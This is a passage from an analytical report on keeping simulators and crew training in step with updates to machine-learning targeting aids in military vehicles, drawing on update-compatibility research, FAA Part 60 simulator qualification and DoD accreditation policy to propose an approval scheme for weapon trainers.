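Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent, and the negative flip rate is only 4 per cent. But 40 of version two's 70 errors, or 57 per cent, are new to an operator who trained on version one. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a paper on language software, calls this last figure the negative flip impact. It is the most useful of the three for a training school because it measures the share of the aid's errors that the old course leaves out.

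The update helps an operator who accepts every label, whose correct decisions rise from 900 to 930. It can harm one who has learned the old model's weaknesses. Suppose an operator catches a share k of the errors that version one made, catches none of the new ones, and never rejects a right label. Then

correct decisions with version one = 900 + 100k

correct decisions with version two = 930 + 30k

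The two are equal when k is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An operator who has learned to catch more than that makes fewer correct decisions with the better model. One who caught half of version one's errors makes 945 correct decisions instead of 950, and also spends time checking 70 kinds of picture that no longer need it.

Retraining can also remove a model's resistance to some deceptions. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes negative flips in robustness, in which an updated model is fooled by a manipulated input that the old version resisted. For example, a model retrained to recognise striped trucks might be fooled by a disguise that did not fool it before.

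How often this would happen to a crew depends on how often the army retrains the model, which public statements leave unclear. The 4th Infantry Division's week of training its models on tanks was part of an experiment and does not show how often a fielded weapon would be retrained. Even so, simulators take far longer than a week to change. F-35 simulators did not keep up with the last two software versions to reach the fleet, even though those came out eight months apart.

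### What an update does to the people using it

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the effect of such updates on people. They paid online workers to sort 150 objects into defective and not defective with an aid called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no reward. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

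Halfway through, some workers' aid was updated from 80 to 85 per cent accuracy. For one group, the new version failed only in cases where the old one had also failed, for example only on small blue squares. For a second group, it also failed on objects that the old version had got right. The first group did better after the update. The second did worse than workers whose aid had stayed at 80 per cent, though its results later stabilised.

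The payments help to explain this. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin could average 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of only 0.2 cents, while each unexpected error cost 16 cents. An experienced crew with a good aid may be in a similar position, because the crew already catches many of the errors that an update removes.

The experiment probably makes relearning look easier than it would be for a gunner. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule about visible features, and workers found out after every object whether they had been right. A gunner may have neither advantage. But an army can train its gunners before they use the new version, which would reduce the disruption.

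Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces such updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models were better overall, but were right on only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases that the old ones had got right. (In the example of the two targeting aids, this compatibility score is 860/900, or 96 per cent.) A 25-fold increase in data is a much bigger change than most updates to a mature model, so the problem is likely to be smaller for a fielded weapon than these results suggest.

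*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding how an update has changed a model, and argues that this difficulty is greatest for people who know the old version well and are confident in it. If so, veteran crews would need retraining first, although armies usually give most of their simulator instruction to beginners.

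Instructors also cannot expect crews to notice that something is wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of ways to show people what an update has changed, cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

Although Patriot's classification rules are handwritten, one software build performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others, according to DOT&E's *Patriot*, from fiscal 2016. The details are classified. Testers found operator training inadequate for complex engagements in that build and the two before it. In the next build, the training software sometimes produced false alerts and displayed scripted targets incorrectly, so crews could have learned to expect errors that occurred only in the training software.

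### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to send the new model to the trainer with every release. If the trainer already runs the old model, this could be as simple as replacing a file, but somebody still has to check the result, in addition to any formal requalification. Updating a trainer can take a long time when the whole flight software changes. For the F-35, engineers began integrating the 30S08 software in August 2024 and expected more than a year to pass before pilots could use an initial version.

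Running the new model on rendered imagery may also fail to show what has changed. In the earlier example of a simulator with good failure agreement, the model's results on the rendered and real scenes differed in 40 of 1,000 cases, the same rate as version two's negative flips here. A simulator could therefore be good enough for teaching a model's main weaknesses and still miss many of the differences between two versions or show false ones.

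Publishing an error summary is cheaper. The developer runs both versions on the same recorded pictures and tells crews, for instance, that the aid now misses fewer tanks in haze and more under nets. The main expense is a large, regularly renewed collection of pictures with known targets. If the 40 new errors are spread over eight conditions, each has only about five, which is too few to tell a real change from chance. The summary would also be valuable to an enemy. Crews might misread it, since the students in Dzindolet's study relied more on an aid once they knew why it erred, even when they should not have. A notice that gave only the rise from 90 to 93 per cent would probably do harm, because it would encourage trust without showing where the new errors were.

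An army could save training time by retraining only the operators whose work the changed errors affect. If 500 gunners each needed a two-hour session after every monthly update, training would take 12,000 hours of their time a year. If, on average, only a quarter of them expected to fight in the conditions where errors had changed, the total would fall to 3,000. The army would need to record which version each gunner had trained on and predict correctly where units were going. The method also works only if errors vary with conditions a gunner can recognise. New errors with no visible pattern would affect every gunner, and instructors could teach little about them except to check more.

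Developers can also constrain the update itself. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the training procedure:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

The ordinary loss measures how wrong the new model is on all the training examples. The extra term gives more weight to errors where the old model was right, and a larger λ increases that penalty. The researchers could make updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more steeply. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but this pushed it towards copying the old mistakes as well.

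A constrained version of the targeting aid might fix only 30 of version one's errors and add 5 new ones. The last row of this table assumes the operator catches half of version one's errors and none of the new ones.

| Per 1,000 pictures | Version one | Version two | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| Errors new to the operator | | 40 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, accepting every label | 900 | 930 | 925 |
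| Correct decisions, catching half the old errors | 950 | 945 | 960 |

The constrained version is slightly less accurate on its own but gives the best result with an experienced operator. These figures are invented, and a real constraint might reduce accuracy much more. New gunners, who never used version one, would get a less accurate model and no benefit from the constraint. The constraint would also leave every crew worse off if the enemy had just found a disguise that worked, because a quick and thorough fix would then matter more than familiar errors.

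Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by fitting updates to individual users. The improvement averaged about 20 per cent and was as high as 300 per cent for some users. A different model for every gunner would be impractical in a tank, because crews change, every version needs testing, and a single simulator could not match every version.

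An army should probably start by running the old and retrained models on the same recordings. The error summary and targeted retraining depend on this comparison, which also shows whether a constraint has worked. Instructors could then show experienced crews the actual pictures whose labels had changed for the worse. This would cost little and would not depend on rendering.

### Terrain and target libraries

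The simulated terrain also goes out of date as buildings collapse, woods lose their leaves and wrecks accumulate along roads. DEVCOM Soldier Center's *Training and Simulation Portfolio Overview* (2026), a presentation by an Army research centre, sets targets for speeding this up:

| Terrain update | Minimum target | More ambitious target |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh between exercises | under 48 hours | under 24 hours |
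| Limited refresh between exercises | under 4 hours | under 1 hour |
| Change during an exercise | under 3 minutes | 10 seconds |

These are research goals and do not show what the Army can do now. The centre wants the terrain to keep matching the real ground and to support calculations such as the effects of munitions. An update could meet both goals and still give a new crater or a burnt field the wrong temperature, which would affect a recognition model that uses a thermal imager.

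Target libraries, the collections of simulated vehicles and equipment, have to be updated as the enemy deliberately changes its equipment. A trainer with only plain Russian trucks went out of date when the striped ones appeared. The Soldier Center is working on ways for staff without software engineering skills to change the list of items in the Army's new constructive simulation, which suggests that such changes currently need an engineer. In a trainer with a learned targeting aid, each new vehicle would also need a signature for every sensor, as decoys do.

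Different organisations often maintain these parts. The F-35 programme office updates the simulated aircraft, while the joint Air Force and Navy organisation manages the surrounding environment and threats. For a learned weapon system, an update to any part can change the errors that trainees see. Shaya's radar networks relied partly on the ground around a vehicle to classify it, so new simulated soil could change the label even if the vehicle and the network stayed the same.

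The trainer's staff can check for this by running the model on a fixed set of scenes after every terrain or target update and comparing the labels with the previous ones. If a familiar error disappears after a terrain update, they need to compare the result with real recordings before letting crews practise on the new version. Otherwise crews may think the aid has improved when the model in their vehicles still makes the same mistake.

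## Flight simulator qualification as a model for approving weapon trainers

In the United States, the FAA must qualify a flight simulator before an airline can count hours in it towards pilot training. Qualification means approving the simulator for stated training tasks after tests against real data. No public rule appears to require a comparable test for a weapon trainer with a machine-learning targeting aid, although the Pentagon's rules on simulation already contain several of the elements such a rule would need.

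### Levels, tests and tolerances

US airlines at first used simulators only to supplement training in the aircraft. In 1980 the FAA began allowing simulators to replace some or all of that training, depending on their qualification level, according to the agency's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). The 2006 rule created Part 60 of the US aviation regulations, which requires a simulator's operator to run a quality management system. Full flight simulators are qualified at four levels, from A to D, and a higher level permits more training tasks.

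The technical standards are in appendices to Part 60 of the online federal code (eCFR), with aeroplane simulators covered in Appendix A. The operator compiles a qualification test guide, a file of results comparing the simulator with the aircraft. In each test, the simulator repeats a manoeuvre from the aircraft's reference data, starting at the same weight and speed, and the results must agree within a tolerance. In a normal climb, airspeed must match within 3 knots and the rate of climb within 5 per cent or 100 feet per minute, whichever is more lenient. If the real aircraft climbed at 2,400 feet per minute, the simulator's rate must be between 2,280 and 2,520. In a normal take-off, the nose's pitch angle must match within 1.5 degrees and the height within 20 feet.

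Pilots also fly the simulator and judge whether it handles like the aircraft, because a simulator can pass every numerical test and still feel wrong. After approval, the operator repeats the numerical tests in instalments each year, and the FAA returns for regular evaluations. The operator must notify the FAA before changing hardware or software that affects how the simulator flies, and the change may lead to a new evaluation. If a component breaks, the simulator loses approval only for the tasks that need that component.

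European rules use the same four letters for full flight simulators and a similar cycle of tests and repeat evaluations. The FAA can base its own approval on another country's evaluation if the United States has an agreement with that country. ICAO's international criteria, Doc 9625, use the training task to determine how faithful each feature of the simulator, such as its motion or sound, has to be.

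### The 2016 amendment on stalls and upsets

The numerical tests originally covered mostly ordinary flight, a gap that the investigation of Flight 587 exposed. According to the FAA's *Air Carrier Training*, the agency required airlines in November 2013 to teach recovery from stalls and upsets, and in March 2016 it set matching standards for simulators in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards*. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that an international committee's work on upset training influenced both these standards and the fourth edition of ICAO's criteria.

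Under the 2016 rule, the operator must declare the range of angle of attack and sideslip in which the simulator's aerodynamic model is valid. For stall training, the range must extend at least 10 degrees past the stall angle. For angles that far past the stall, the operator can use wind-tunnel results and engineering analysis instead of flight-test data, as the company behind the representative 737 stall model did, if a pilot with experience of stalls in the aircraft confirms the result.

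For upset training, the operator maps the range in three regions, according to whether the data come from flight tests, from wind tunnels and analysis, or from extrapolation. The instructor's station must show when the simulated aircraft leaves the validated range. It must also show the pilot's control inputs and the aircraft's operating limits, so an instructor would now see a trainee pushing the rudder fully from side to side.

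### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Pentagon's general policy on simulation, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), separates three steps. Verification checks that the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use. The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on testing autonomous systems, lists this instruction among its governing policies.

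The policy covers models and simulations that support any of the department's processes, which is broad enough to include trainers. Whoever approves a model or simulation has to record its version, intended use and limitations. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether foreign forces are accurately represented, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain. A US trainer that simulates Russian tanks could therefore need to involve at least two outside agencies, even before its targeting aid is considered.

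But the policy sets no tolerances, and it lets each part of the department tailor the process. An army office could follow the policy and still accredit a trainer without checking whether the recognition model fails on the same scenes in the trainer as it does in the field.

Stricter requirements apply to simulations that replace live data in official weapon tests. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires validation to cover a stated range of conditions, because a simulation may be valid only in some conditions. Testers have to justify the amount of data statistically, for example by calculating how many trials they need to detect a given error. They may not validate a simulation with data used to build it. If no live data exist, they have to discuss the results in light of that limitation,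 which may rule out accreditation. A trainer falls under this manual only if it also produces official test results.

A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers weapons that contain AI, mainly models trained on labelled examples. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see and include examples unlike the training data. They must also evaluate whether users can predict the system's behaviour when it leaves its expected range and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. A trainer should teach these skills, but the manual requires a test only of the weapon and its users, not a separate test of whether the trainer was effective.

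### Eight years to accredit the F-35 simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment is a good example of military accreditation because it serves both testing and training. Testers needed it for 64 trials against modern threats that they could not assemble on a real range. According to DOT&E, the validation team compared the simulator's components, and then the whole simulated system, with F-35 flight-test data. The Georgia Tech Research Institute helped compare the individual systems and the software that combines data from the aircraft's sensors into one picture. The simulator's software updates have lagged behind the F-35's.

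A government team took over the project from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. It had underestimated the work, and the schedule slipped by almost a year every year for the next six years. In late 2022 the operational testers proposed what AFOTEC, the Air Force's test centre, calls a "non-traditional" approach, in which they joined the validation team and took over management of the whole simulator programme. A committee accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. DOT&E reported that it still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in the models of the aircraft and the threats.

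The testers finished all 64 trials by 21 September. The results contributed to a classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the aircraft the next month, according to DOT&E. By the time of the trials, Lockheed Martin had produced 628 F-35s for the US services.

The testers' new role probably sped up the work, but it put people who needed the simulator in charge of getting it ready for approval. Before allowing the trials, DOT&E provided an outside check by assessing how the testers had dealt with the deficiencies. A civil aviation regulator has no deadline of its own that depends on the simulator passing.

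The trials also covered conditions that the flight data could not confirm directly, because no range had the same dense set of threats. A trainer for a targeting aid would have a similar gap whenever it showed an enemy vehicle that nobody had recorded with the real sensor.

Training on the next version is due to start before validation ends. DOT&E reported that the programme planned to give the initial version only limited checks that existing functions still worked, then continue validation through fiscal 2026. If the schedule held, pilots could practise for about a year on software not yet accredited for testing. This may be sensible, because accreditation is for a specific use and training may need less accuracy than testing. But the public reports do not describe what checks the simulator has to pass for training.

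### A proposed scheme for learned weapon trainers

The table's middle column lists existing civil rules, and the right-hand column lists proposals that no armed force appears to have publicly adopted.

| | Existing rule for flight simulators | Proposal for weapon trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | Measurements from the aircraft | Recordings of known vehicles through the real sensor, with the fielded model's labels |
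| Tolerance | For example, rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet per minute | At least 41 of 50 real failures recur in the trainer, in each condition |
| Validated range | Angle of attack and sideslip | Listed weather, ground, vehicles, distances and viewing angles |
| Users' judgement | Pilots assess handling | Crews assess controls, timing and workload |
| Repeat checks | Numerical tests spread over the year | The same scenes every quarter, with some new recordings every year |
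| Changes | Notice to the regulator and, where needed, a new evaluation | A rerun of all scenes before crews train on a new model |
| Levels | A to D | Three levels, according to how the trainer produces the aid's errors |

The lowest of the three levels would cover trainers with scripted errors. An army could use them to teach the display and the drill for responding to a wrong label, but not how often the aid fails. Trainers at the middle level would draw errors from logs or from error rates measured in each condition, and could teach crews which conditions call for more checking. Trainers at the highest level would run the fielded model on rendered imagery. Only these would need the full test of failure agreement, and only these could replace some practice with the real aid.

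The tolerance of 41 out of 50 comes from the kind of calculation that the Pentagon's test manual requires. A trainer that really repeats only 70 per cent of the model's failures has a 4 per cent chance of passing. At 85 per cent the chance is 79 per cent, and at 90 per cent it rises to 98 per cent. An army could choose other numbers, and might want a higher standard for friendly vehicles that the aid labels as hostile than for wrecks it labels as tanks.

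The pass mark has to be lower in conditions where two real recordings often disagree. If a second real recording reproduces only 80 per cent of the failures, a perfect renderer would fail this test more than half the time.

The trainer also has to meet a limit on false failures, which occur when it shows the model failing in scenes that the real model handles correctly. Suppose the real model makes 50 errors in 5,000 scenes and the trainer reproduces 41 of them. If the trainer also shows failures in 5 per cent of the other 4,950 scenes, it adds about 248 false failures, and only about one in seven of the failures that trainees see is real. For an accurate aid, a limit based on the percentage of correctly handled scenes would therefore be misleading. The trainer should instead meet the same standard in reverse, with at least 41 of every 50 simulated failures also occurring in the real model.

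Crews would have a narrower role than pilots do in civil qualification. They can judge whether the sight turns at the right speed or whether the labels arrive too quickly, but they should not decide whether the pictures are good enough for the recognition model, which can react to differences that people barely see.

The instructor's screen could use three regions like those in the 2016 rule. The first would mean that the trainer had passed the paired test in the current conditions. The second would mean that developers had tested the fielded model on real recordings but had not compared those recordings with rendered copies. The third would cover everything else. If an instructor moved a tank under a camouflage net that nobody had tested, the display would change to the third region, and the after-action review would leave out any lesson about how well the aid works with nets.

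A model update would require rerunning the old and new versions on both the real recordings and their rendered copies. In the earlier example, 40 of the new model's 70 errors were negative flips (cases the old model got right), so a test of the old model's failures would not cover them. If the new errors were all in haze, the trainer would lose its approval for practice in haze until it passed again, but crews could continue with everything else, as under the civil rule on broken components.

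Such a rerun could be much quicker than the F-35 simulator's accreditation, because testers can show old recordings to a new recognition model, whereas an aircraft modification may require new test flights. At normal speed, 5,000 ten-second clips take about 14 hours to play, or 28 hours for both the real and rendered versions. People still have to investigate differences between the two sets of results. Testers also have to include some new recordings each year, because developers who keep seeing results from the same recordings may tune the model or the renderer to them.

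### No complete list of conditions

Nobody can list everything that might make a recognition model fail. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Even a short list of ten conditions with three settings each (such as clear air, light haze and thick haze) gives 59,049 combinations, which is too many to test.

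Testers can reduce that number by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. Fewer than 20 kinds of scene are enough for this, though each kind still needs many recordings. This is a form of combinatorial testing, which the Pentagon's manual on AI-enabled weapons mentions. Testing pairs would find a failure that requires both haze and a net, but could miss one that also requires a low sun.

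Civil regulators can qualify a flight simulator without covering every flight condition. For decades they approved simulators for ordinary training without good stall data, and the approval was useful as long as nobody relied on it for stalls. A weapon trainer could likewise be approved for a few conditions at first, then for others as more recordings are collected.

This answers only part of the objection, because the instructor's display would stay in the first region if the mud pattern were unlisted. Instructors should therefore treat that region as a record of past tests. They would still need live trials and recordings from the field to find missing conditions. Crews would also need some practice with failures that nobody can explain.

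### Too few failures

A good aid rarely fails, so collecting enough failures to compare takes many recordings. The number of scenes needed for an average of 50 failures is 50 divided by the model's error rate.

| Model's error rate in the condition | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 125 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 1% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 |

With an error rate of 1 per cent, a separate test in each of eight conditions would need 40,000 scenes. Video does not solve the problem, because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. If a recording has m frames and the correlation between their results is r, the frames are worth about

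m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent pictures. For 30 frames with a correlation of 0.9, that is 30 / 27.1, or about 1.1. The tester gains almost nothing from the other 29 frames and has to move the vehicle, change the viewpoint or come back in different weather.

Testers need fewer scenes if they concentrate on conditions in which the aid often fails, which is also where the test is most useful. In the earlier example of poor contrast, the error rate was 40 per cent, so 125 scenes would be enough. Concentrating on such conditions does not distort the result, because the test measures what share of failures recur, not how common failures are. Testers can also use real recordings from routine exercises, provided that someone knows what each vehicle was.

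The test is probably impractical for an error rate of one in 1,000. In that case, the trainer should not be approved to teach that kind of failure with the running model, and instructors should stage it from a script. Rare errors can still matter a great deal if they endanger friendly vehicles, and an army would have to rely on other safeguards against those, such as IFF and shared maps of friendly positions.

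### Whether a faithful trainer teaches

A trainer could pass every proposed test and still leave its crews no better at catching errors. Part 60 mostly tests the device, while the stall experiment and the Berlin experiments both suggest that people can learn a good deal from imperfect simulations. Similarly, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical measures of AI weapons in general may not correspond to performance in operations.

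Crews still need failure agreement to learn when the real aid is likely to be wrong, but it does not guarantee that they will learn this. An army therefore needs to approve the course separately from the trainer. In US civil aviation, the FAA already qualifies the simulator and separately approves the airline's training programme.

Before approving a course, an army could use real recordings to run the transfer test described earlier, and require graduates to tell right labels from wrong ones better than the control group. This requirement is also a proposal. The Pentagon's testers already have to assess whether users recognise an AI weapon's unexpected behaviour, so they could collect some of the data for this test during those assessments.

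The two approvals could give different results. If crews trained on a cheap scripted trainer did as well on the real recordings as crews trained on one that runs the fielded model, the army would have little reason to pay for the second. Choosing the scripted trainer would also avoid putting copies of the model in every training centre.
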